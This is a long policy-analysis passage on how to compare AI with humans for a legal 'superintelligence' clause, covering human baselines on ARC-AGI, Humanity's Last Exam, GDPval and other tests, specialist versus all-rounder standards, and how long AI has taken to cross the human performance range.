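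Chollet and his co-authors got this result by testing 407 members of the public and keeping only tasks that at least two people could solve. The human score of 100% therefore follows from their rule for choosing tasks. ARC Prize also removed from the evaluation sets the tasks that programs had solved in the 2020 competition. This selection makes sense for a test meant to find things that people can do and AI cannot, but it is a poor basis for judging which is better overall, because it leaves out the puzzles that humans failed and some that software solved.

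An individual scores much lower than 100%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, gives 60% for the average test-taker and attributes the 100% to expert panels. Chollet and colleagues, however, describe the testers as non-experts and report that people solved 75% of the tasks they tried, averaged by task, and 66% of the individual test grids.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even 60% is too high for the tasks the leaderboard uses to rank AI systems. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of these tasks solved it, which gives 53% at most. The easier public training tasks probably explain why the 75% is higher. The writer knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the whole set.

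ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game could enter the test only if at least two of them independently finished every level the first time they saw it. "Humans solve 100%" means that every game passed this check, not that any one person solved them all. Participants got through only about nine games in a 90-minute session.

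ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the number of attempts and solutions for each of the 25 public games. All ten players finished one game, while only two of twelve finished another. Across all 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The private games, on which ARC Prize ranks AI systems, are harder for both humans and AI, so the human success rate on them is probably lower.

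A success rate of 42% is compatible with "100% solvable" because the check is fairly easy to pass. If each of ten players has a 20% chance of finishing a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two will finish it.

An AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 measures its efficiency. For each level the AI completes, the scorers divide the human baseline's number of actions by the AI's and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the AI gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish.

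The baseline comes from the median person among those who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. An AI that scores 100% has therefore played about as efficiently as a typical successful player. That is better than most visitors to the test centre did, but it doesn't show how the AI compares with the best player in the world.

The foundation first used the second-best player. It switched to the median partly because an early lucky choice could give one player an action count that nobody else could match by reasoning. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The paper also reports a stricter baseline, a "best first-run playthrough" that combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, like adding up the best decathlon marks of different athletes. Using this baseline would change scores more. If the pooled player needed half as many actions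 as the median one, an AI that matched the median would score 25% instead of 100%.

### Measuring the best specialists

To apply the specialist standard, an evaluator needs the best person in each domain, working hard on the problem with their usual tools and enough time. None of the baselines above comes from such people, and a small random sample will almost never include them. A random sample of ten members of a profession has about a one in ten chance of including anyone from its top 1%. In the bell-curve profession of a million members described earlier, the best member is about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten randomly chosen members is on average only 1.5 standard deviations above it, and the best of a thousand is 3.2.

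Recruiting by reputation works better where a field keeps records. Chess has ratings and mathematics has prizes, so an evaluator can invite people known to be near the top. Tax law has nothing as reliable, so an evaluator would have to combine nominations with a screening test. Some abilities have no profession to recruit from. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between success on their puzzles and a person's occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. For such tasks, an evaluator can only screen many people and retest the best.

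The retest matters because the highest score in a group is partly luck. Suppose ten experts would each average 70% over many tests. On a single test of 100 questions, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the top scorer will get about 77% although all ten are equally good. A second test with new questions corrects for this luck. A small sample also tends to underestimate the best human, because it can leave out stronger people, and recruiting better people corrects that error. The two errors don't reliably cancel out.

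Pay affects how hard people try. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, participants received $115–150 for 90 minutes and $5 for each task they solved. The LessWrong post points out that this made it profitable to abandon a hard puzzle quickly and move on to an easier one. The ARC-AGI-3 sessions offered similar pay, and the foundation excluded some people who had rushed through the games in this way. A prize for the highest score, like the one Epoch AI offered its teams, would probably work better for finding the best human.

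Time limits can lower human scores more than AI scores. In a survey after the FrontierMath competition, participants reported spending about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thought that people might have done substantially better with more time. A leading mathematician may work on a problem for months, so a score from one afternoon measures how well people do mathematics quickly and is weak evidence of the most they can achieve.

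It is harder to decide which tools the humans may use. Epoch AI let its teams search the web and write code but banned generative AI, which many professionals now use every day. If specialists can use the AI being tested, they can copy its answers whenever theirs are worse, so the AI could hardly ever beat them. A regulator should therefore either exclude AI tools or allow only those that existed on a fixed date.

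Finally, the test must be hard enough to distinguish the best human from a good one. Chollet and colleagues concede that ARC-AGI-1 was not, because people at the upper end of the range could solve more than 97% of it without much effort. Faulty questions can also lower the highest score a person can get. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the GPQA Diamond questions may be invalid, and a chemist who answers those correctly could lose marks.

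### Measuring the best all-rounder

The all-rounder standard requires the same people to sit the whole set of tests, though they need not include the record-holder in every domain. Scores taken from different people in each domain are not enough, even if they include the average and the record. In the earlier table, Ann, Ben and Cy each score 9 in a different domain and 3 in the other two, so the average in every domain is 5 and the best score is 9. If Ann instead scored 9 in all three domains while Ben and Cy scored 3 in all of them, the averages and records would be the same. But the AI with three sixes, which had the highest total in the first case, would lose to Ann by 27 points to 18.

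Of these tests, ARC-AGI-1 comes closest to the right kind of baseline. Two people scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks, and together they solved all of them. But the tasks are puzzles of one type, not work from separate professions. *H-ARC* (2024), a larger study of the public tasks, found that 98.8% of them were solved by at least one person, but it gave each task to only about ten people. The German knowledge quiz described earlier has the right design, because the same people answered questions in every field, but it tested only factual knowledge.

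At one minute a question, a person would need about 235 hours, or nearly six working weeks, to answer MMLU's whole test set. A sample of 20 questions from each subject would cut this to 19 hours. For somebody who gets about half of them right, chance would typically move the overall score by only about 1.5 points, but each subject score by about 11. The sample would therefore be good enough for comparing totals, but much less reliable for the head-to-head version, which depends on who is ahead in each subject.

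If the AI is far ahead, an evaluator might not need to find the best all-rounder and can instead estimate a score that no human could plausibly exceed. On MMLU, for example, a person with full marks in ten subjects and 60% in the other 47 would average 67%, well below an AI that scored 80%. But the assumed 60% may be too low, because many MMLU subjects are at school or college level and a well-educated person knows something about most of them.

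An open contest would test such an assumption. The regulator could publish the AI's total and offer a prize to anyone who beats it under supervision. One winner would prove that the AI fails the total-score version. If nobody won, the AI might still fail, but the result would be better evidence that it passes than the average of a few hundred strangers, provided the prize was large enough to attract serious contestants.

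### What to publish with a baseline

An official who relies on somebody else's human baseline needs to know who took the test and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks testers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. It asks testers without a human baseline to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible.

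Researchers often leave out such details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how papers in language technology describe the people who judge AI-written text. It found that 65% gave no information about the recruitment platform and 29% gave none about the judges' backgrounds. The judges were marking an AI's work, not competing with it, but reports of human baselines may well have similar gaps.

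Missing details matter because "human performance" can sound more impressive than the test behind it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. For six of the tasks, the test's creators had hired online workers and trained them briefly on 30 examples. The paper calls such baselines unreliable. An AI could outperform these workers without coming close to the best linguist.

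To apply either standard, an official needs every participant's score in every domain, with names removed, as well as a list of qualifications. The official can't identify the best specialist from an average, or the best all-rounder from separate results for each domain. ARC Prize has published step-by-step recordings of all 342 attempts at its public games, so anyone can check that most people who tried a test described as "100% solvable by humans" failed it.

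## Judging today's systems by each standard

People who work on AI often say that current models know more than any single person. If they are right, a ban that uses the all-rounder standard would cover products already on sale. The claim is plausible, since a chatbot can discuss contract law and organic chemistry in thirty languages, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A test would require individual people's scores across many professional fields, so an official has to judge the claim from other evidence.

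### The argument that human-level AI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* gives their starting definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California:

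- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.
- Expert level: gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues argue that the leading LLMs have reached the expert level. Very few people could do everything listed at that level, so it is good evidence of breadth. But their conclusion is more modest than the claim that LLMs beat everyone. Johnson quotes Chen as saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". They set a pass mark that ordinary adults meet and ask whether LLMs meet it too. A model could do that without outscoring anybody, so their argument neither depends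 on nor establishes either version of the all-rounder standard.

Some of the objections on Daily Nous matter less to an official than to a philosopher. Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. This is a good objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, but a clause about "performance" would cover the look-up table too. Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks general intelligence may require forming and pursuing new goals. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately when asked would count as intelligent even without goals. Such an oracle could trigger the Sanders–Casar ban by meeting the ban's human comparison, but it would fail the autonomy condition in S. 2938.

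A similar debate took place in 2023 about much weaker models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots were already general in the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they spoke, and their ability to follow instructions for tasks they had not seen before. This list is closer to the head-to-head version than to adding up scores. Languages are the easiest to check, because the models could converse in dozens of them and hardly any person can.

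Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed only that the models were competent, and conceded that passing law and medical exams did not qualify a model to be a lawyer or doctor. A week later, Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that such announcements had been made before and were still false. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

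### An exam wider than anyone's education

The best evidence for the total-score version comes from tests that span more fields than one person can study. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), its creators rejected any question that AI could already answer. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 scored 8%. By November 2025, Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without web search or other tools.

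The exam's creators published no score for an individual who sat all of it, and there doesn't seem to be one from anybody else. A rough estimate has to do instead. Suppose a very learned person is an expert in 5 of 100 equally weighted subjects, gets 90% of the questions right in those, and gets 5% right elsewhere by guessing. Their score is

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.25%

This person would have narrowly beaten o1 and lost badly to Gemini 3 Pro. To match Gemini, they would need to be an expert in about 38 of the subjects.

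However, the subjects are not equally weighted, and about 41% of the questions are mathematics. A mathematician who got 90% of those right and 5% of the rest would score 40%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. If the exam's eight subject groups counted equally, the same mathematician would score 16%. Real mathematicians would do much worse than 90%, since the questions come from many branches of the subject, so Gemini was probably ahead of everyone. But an official who wants to measure breadth should reweight the results first.

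The exam left out questions that AI could answer. This made it harder for AI than for people, so a high score is more impressive. But most of the questions are public, so a developer could have trained a newer model on the answers, deliberately or not, which would make its score less trustworthy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing test questions, or using similar new ones, to detect this.

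The University of Sydney article also argues that such exams measure task performance, not intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that an excellent result on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability, and that odd errors don't by themselves disprove general intelligence. Humanity's Last Exam covers a hundred subjects, but nearly all its questions are of one type, with a short answer that an examiner can check. Specialists also do other types of work, such as a tax adviser finding out what a client forgot to mention.

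### Answering questions and doing the work

This is the main complaint of *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that a test isolates a narrow skill and removes the context that makes real work difficult, and that companies increasingly train models on material resembling the tests. In the medical studies they cite, models became unreliable after small changes to the questions. The models also still answered correctly when key information was missing, which suggests that they had found a shortcut.

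In another experiment, models judged how reliable news sources are and often reached the same verdict as human raters. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently. This difference doesn't show up in a test that scores only the final answer.

Their other evidence is more out of date. They cite workplace studies from 2023, in which AI could reliably do only a small part of a typical job, and they say the models of early 2026 lacked persistent goals and struggled with long tasks. Newer agents can work unsupervised for longer, although some still need people to check and correct their work.

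All this is strong evidence that today's systems fail the specialist standard, because a model that cannot hold down a job as a tax adviser is far from beating the best one. It is much weaker evidence that they fail the all-rounder standard, because the human in that comparison cannot do most of the jobs either. How much weaker depends on the scoring. Suppose examiners mark work in 300 occupations out of 100. The AI gets 40 in each, which no employer would accept. A gifted person gets 90 in three occupations and 5 in the other 297. The AI has the higher average, 40 to about 6, and the higher score in 297 occupations.

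Now suppose the examiners award one point for each job the candidate could do unsupervised for a year, and nothing for partial success. The AI loses on the total, 0 points to the person's 3. It also loses head-to-head, because the person wins 3 occupations and the other 297 are ties. Chen and colleagues and their critics could therefore agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it is broader than a person. The word "performance" in a clause suggests degrees, which favours partial credit, but a drafter who means complete jobs should say so.

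In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd objects to comparing AI with random people, because employers hire specialists. He therefore prefers Google DeepMind's percentile scale, which compares AI with skilled adults. He reports that DeepMind's researchers still classed current systems as "emerging" AGI, below "competent", in their 2025 update. A model in that class can still pass the all-rounder standard. If it ranked above 30% of the practitioners in each of 300 fields, it would fall short of the median that "competent" requires, but nobody alive could match it in more than a few fields.

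### The same question for basic abilities

The result changes if the domains are basic mental abilities, which everybody has to some degree. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. For each ability, they describe tasks with examples, and an assessor tries these on the model and judges whether it can do them. There is no fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time.

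| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tasks for storing memories include summarizing the end of a novel that the user shared the day before. Developers partly make up for weak memory storage by letting a model take in a lot of text at once, so that the user can supply the novel again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a contortion and argue that it fails for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Reynolds (2025) criticizes the scoring itself in *From Checklists to Clusters*, because a system that retains nothing between sessions could still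 earn nine points for speed.

Hendrycks and colleagues report no human scores, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't show that it does worse than the average person. Full marks represent someone who has mastered all ten abilities, so most adults would score below 100%. Someone who scored 5 on every ability would total 50. GPT-5 would beat this person on total score but not on a majority of abilities, because it would be ahead on five and behind on the other five. It would lose on both counts to someone who scored 8 on every ability.

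The scale also has a maximum, so if even one person gets full marks, no AI can exceed them in total or on any single ability. A regulator could use the scale to check whether an AI has matched an educated adult, but not to show that it has surpassed everybody.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results so that strengths make up for weaknesses much less. It replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, and the paper gives their geometric mean as 1.9.

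A true geometric mean of these numbers would be zero, because one of them is zero. The published figure is consistent with replacing that zero with 0.0001, but replacing it with 1 would give about 19, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. For a list of professions, this method would also lower people's scores more than AI's, since every person would score close to zero in hundreds of them.

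Hendrycks and colleagues don't appear to have scored any later model. In October 2025 they thought a model was unlikely to reach 100% within a year. An official could repeat the assessment on a current model, and should pay most attention to long-term memory storage, the only ability on which both models scored zero.

### If people are not general either

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, rejects the assumption behind the debate. Its best example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. A programmer can fairly easily write software that plays much better than he does, so Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people. The paper argues that people are similarly bad at most possible tasks but can't see these blind spots.

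Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the brain is general in another sense, because it could learn anything a computer can compute if it had enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

This makes the all-rounder standard a low bar, but LeCun and his co-authors don't conclude that AGI has arrived, and they attribute claims that it has to loose terminology. They would instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks.

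Their dispute with Hassabis matters for a clause that refers to human "capabilities". A developer could argue that a person's capabilities include what they could learn in twenty years, and that a model that cannot store what it learns falls short of that. The word "performance" leaves much less room for this argument because it refers to what someone can do now.

The chess example also shows why it matters whether several models count as one. A chatbot alone may lose to Carlsen, but any good chess program beats him. If the developer connects the two, the combined system meets the specialist standard for chess. A developer could do the same in any field with a strong specialised program, though few fields have one as strong as those for chess.

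Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparing AI with individuals because they see human intelligence as social, embodied and collective. On their view, an AI that surpasses one person has not surpassed human intelligence. This argument supports comparing AI with humanity combined, and drafters who accept it should state that standard in the definition.

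### The best specialists, field by field

Researchers have compared AI with strong humans in several fields, though seldom with the best in the world, as the specialist standard requires.

| Field | Humans in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Anyone who had tried the same open problems | AI solved some that people had not |
| Competitive programming | Top university teams; finalists in an elite contest | AI beat every team but lost to one finalist |
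| Persuasion | Debate champions; professional canvassers | AI did better |
| Office and professional tasks | Experienced professionals | AI did at least as well in 71% of comparisons |
| Using a computer | Computer science students | About equal |
| AI research | Researchers who had written papers on the same questions | AI fell short |

#### Mathematics and programming

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 of these problems, whereas the best score on the original set in July 2025 was about 5%. No individual has a comparable score. The mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers to their own, but few could have solved most of the others.

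Open problems allow a better comparison with specialists, because an AI that solves one has succeeded where everyone else who tried had failed. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that those without such proofs could contain errors.

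When AI solves an open problem, it is hard to find out who had already tried. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI solved some of the problems left by Paul Erdős mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques. They add that some of these problems had remained open because they were obscure. These comments were about earlier systems, but the same question applies to each new result. AI has probably reached or passed the best specialists at solving clearly stated problems. There is less evidence that it matches them at deciding which problems are worth solving, which is also part of a mathematician's work.

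Programming contests have better records of who is best. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best student team solved 11. At another elite final that year, run by the Japanese company AtCoder, the programmer Przemysław Dębiak came first and an OpenAI model came second. Models have improved since, so the best ones today may well beat every contestant.

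Professional programming is harder to judge. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, considers the company's Claude model comparable at coding to its top engineers. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in rating the model highly. The engineers are probably excellent programmers, but they may not include the best in the world.

#### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the specialist standard in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike the humans in most AI tests, the debate champions had at least proved their skill in competition.

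The debaters may not be the best people at changing a stranger's mind, because they win by impressing judges. The size of the AI's lead over the professional canvassers matters more, because even someone twice as good as them would raise less money than the AI. So the AI probably meets the specialist standard for this kind of persuasion, in short encounters with the public. Persuading a colleague over several years, with a reputation at stake, is a different skill.

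#### Professional work and computer use

GDPval, an OpenAI test, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience did the tasks, and other professionals compared the results with an AI's without knowing which was which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's work was as good as the professionals' or better in 70.9% of the comparisons.

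If the graders made no mistakes and everyone worked at their usual level, that result would put GPT-5.2 at about the 71st percentile of such professionals. In a profession of a million people, about 290,000 would be better. This estimate is too high because it counts ties in the AI's favour, but also too low because grading errors and off days push the result towards 50%. Neither correction would be likely to place the model level with the best person in the profession. The test also gives the AI a well-defined task and the necessary files, which a professional often has to get from a client first.

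This test differs from GDPval-AA, a version that Artificial Analysis runs. *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that another AI compares two models' outputs and ranks the models like chess players. GPT-5.2 had a rating of 1,428 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,399, so the judge should prefer GPT-5.2 about 54% of the time. No human has a rating in GDPval-AA, so it cannot show whether an AI meets either standard.

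OSWorld tests computer use with tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Its human score of about 72% comes from computer science students who were mostly new to the programs. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Matching those students doesn't show how a model compares with an accountant who has used spreadsheets every day for twenty years.

#### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' results. A rerun of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

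The agents competed against a team that had already chosen the question and worked on it, so they were compared with specialists, though not necessarily the best ones. The team members also judged the agents' answer, which rivaled their own, and this could have made them stricter.

Two cases are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Agents that succeed half the time would fail both cases a quarter of the time. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that AI has caught up with the best researchers, and this field matters more than most to people who worry about runaway growth in capability.

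### The verdicts

Showing that an AI meets a "most domains" clause requires evidence from more than half of a list of domains, and these fields are only a handful. They also aren't a random sample, because researchers tend to test AI in fields where results are easy to check, which are also the fields where developers can train models most easily. AI is therefore probably weaker in untested fields, such as running a school or negotiating a merger.

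Written exams are the only area where AI might be close to meeting the specialist standard in many fields. The leading models already score well above the experts on GPQA Diamond, and even the world's best chemist might not do better, because some of the questions are probably invalid. But the best people in a field have rarely taken such exams, so nobody knows how many fields AI leads.

The percentages in the table are judgements about how likely each verdict is to be right.

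| Standard | What the test measures | Do the best current models meet it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder, total score | Exam questions across many professions and sciences, equally weighted | Yes | 95% |
| All-rounder, head-to-head | The same exam questions | Yes | 90% |
| All-rounder, either version | Whole jobs without supervision, pass or fail | Probably not | 65% |
| All-rounder, either version | Ten basic abilities, on the scale in *A Definition of AGI* | No | 95% |
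| Specialist, in most domains | Exam questions | Unclear | About even |
| Specialist, in most domains | Professional work | No | 90% |
| Specialist, in every domain | Professional work | No | 99% |

The verdict on whole jobs is the least certain of the firm verdicts. A person who can do just a few jobs beats an AI that can do none, but a model that could do ten simple jobs unsupervised would beat nearly everybody. Some companies may already have such a model, most likely for routine work such as translation or customer support.

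These verdicts also bear on the court case imagined earlier, in which a developer argued that the all-rounder standard would leave the new department with almost nothing to charter. If the court measured performance with exam questions, the developer would be right, because the leading models already outscore every individual. The prosecutor's best answer would be to measure whole jobs instead, but the developer's model might not count as superintelligent under that test.

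## Working out when each standard would be met

Current models probably already outscore every individual on exam questions across many fields, but they trail the best specialists at most professional work. Choosing the specialist standard over the all-rounder standard therefore delays a halt, by an amount that depends on how quickly AI progresses from ordinary to best-human performance within a field. Even the most learned all-rounder is close to ordinary in most professional fields, so AI passes that person early in each field and the best specialist only at the end. If this progress typically takes a year, the two standards would be met about a year apart, but if it takes forty years, a drafter who chooses the wrong standard could mistime the halt by decades.

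Some people expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly. They argue that, on a scale of all possible minds, the village idiot and Einstein are so close together that AI should get from one to the other with little extra effort. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes this argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a version of it. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, compared the idea with the history of chess programs, which spent about four decades beating better and better players before they surpassed Garry Kasparov.

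### How long past crossings took

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compiled such histories for several tasks. Chess has some of the best records because players have numerical ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the first program at a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957, although that date comes from a chart with no stated source. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts therefore concludes that programs finished crossing the human range in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851.

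That is 49 years, with an average gain of about 43 rating points a year. If the gain had been steady, programs would have needed about 31 years to get from an average player's 1500 to Kasparov's level, but only 15 years from a typical professional's 2200. The delay between the standards therefore also depends on how good the all-rounder is at the task.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill, from some time before 1987 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. But Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a world champion in six months. A regulator waiting for programs to start beating professionals would have had only that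 much warning.

The other histories have weaker end points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws and the program Chinook took the world title without ever having beaten him. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) stops at a 2018 win over a strong professional who was apparently 13th in that year's world series, so AI had not yet crossed the full human range.

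AI crossed the range of human performance fastest in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that this took three years, from 2012 to 2015. The bottom of the range is the median accuracy of five people, 81%, and the top is the 94.9% accuracy of one trained person. Hardly anyone practises sorting these pictures, so a dedicated expert might have done better, and the crossing might then have taken longer.

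Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looked at programs that detect an eye disease from photographs. The first, in 1996, performed just below the average eye specialist, and a Google program matched eight specialists in 2016. Johnson describes this as about ten years, but by these dates AI took twenty years to cover a small part of the human range.

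| Task | Start | End | Length | Human level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years | Highest-rated player |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | World champion, in drawn games |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | Top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years | A strong professional |
| Eye disease | 1996, just below specialists | 2016 | 20 years | Typical specialists |
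| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | One trained person |

### Is the crossing getting shorter?

Recent crossings look much faster. AI systems won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without solving its hardest problem, and according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several got perfect scores a year later. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in fourteen months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI also passed expert scores on tests of graduate-level science, software engineering and structured medical diagnosis between 2023 and 2026.

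The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates when AI passed several levels of human performance. It places AI models and tests on one scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. The Lab used published human scores on technical and scientific tests to add groups of people to the scale as if they were models.

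| Group | Position on the scale | When AI passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

A "skilled generalist" here is mostly an educated person working outside their own field, such as a biologist answering chemistry questions. The best all-rounder is in much the same position in most fields, but would probably do somewhat better. So on technical test questions, an AI would meet the two standards at most about three years and eight months apart, the time from February 2024 to October 2027.

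The end date is the least reliable part. The "top performer" level is based on only two human scores, one from a three-time olympiad gold medallist on competition mathematics and one from the top player on a test called GeoBench. The Lab gives a range of May 2027 to March 2028, but that range does not account for error in the top performers' level. The strongest model in its data was GPT-5, and given the later FrontierMath results, AI may have passed top performers in mathematics earlier than projected.

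The Lab also left out eight of the 38 tests because they are easy for people and have been hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human ranked as more capable than the experts, partly because few average people had taken the hard tests and partly because a single scale cannot describe uneven abilities. Leaving out the eight tests makes the scale more sensible, but it also removes some of the areas in which AI was slowest to reach the level of the average human.

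For tasks with answers that an examiner can check, the crossing has probably shortened from decades, as in board games, to between two and five years. The evidence is weaker for other work because the slow crossings aren't finished. Any crossing that AI both started and finished since 2022 necessarily took less than five years, so counting only finished crossings makes the typical one look shorter than it is.

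The human level used for comparison has also changed. AI had to beat Kasparov at chess and Ke Jie at Go, whereas a recent "expert" score may come from a few PhDs who took a test one afternoon. Tracking AI only until it reaches their level leaves out the further progress needed to match the best specialist. Margondai and colleagues still judge that humans have a decisive advantage in reliability over long tasks, in genuinely new problems and in learning from few examples, all of which matter more in a job than in an exam.

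### An invented example with ten domains

AI starts on different domains at different times, so the date on which a clause is triggered depends on those starting dates as well as the length of each crossing. Suppose there are ten domains, and AI passes people in the years below. All these dates are invented, including the past ones.

| Domain | AI passes the strongest all-rounder | AI passes the best specialist | Delay |
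|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years |
| B | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |
| C | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |
| D | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years |
| E | 2024 | 2027 | 3 years |
| F | 2024 | 2028 | 4 years |
| G | 2025 | 2029 | 4 years |
| H | 2026 | 2031 | 5 years |
| I | 2029 | 2034 | 5 years |
| J | 2038 | 2040 | 2 years |

"Most" of ten domains means at least six, and nine is a fair reading of "essentially all". The clause then fires in these years:

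| Share of domains | Against the strongest all-rounder | Against the best specialists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most (six) | 2024 | 2028 | 4 years |
| Essentially all (nine) | 2029 | 2034 | 5 years |
| Every (ten) | 2038 | 2040 | 2 years |

Here the share of domains matters more than the comparison class. Switching between the all-rounder and the best specialists moves the date by two to five years, while changing "most" domains to "every" domain moves it by twelve years for the specialists and fourteen for the all-rounder. A clause that requires AI to beat the all-rounder in essentially all domains would be met a year later than one that requires it to beat the best specialists in most. An official therefore can't tell from the comparison class alone which of two clauses is stricter.

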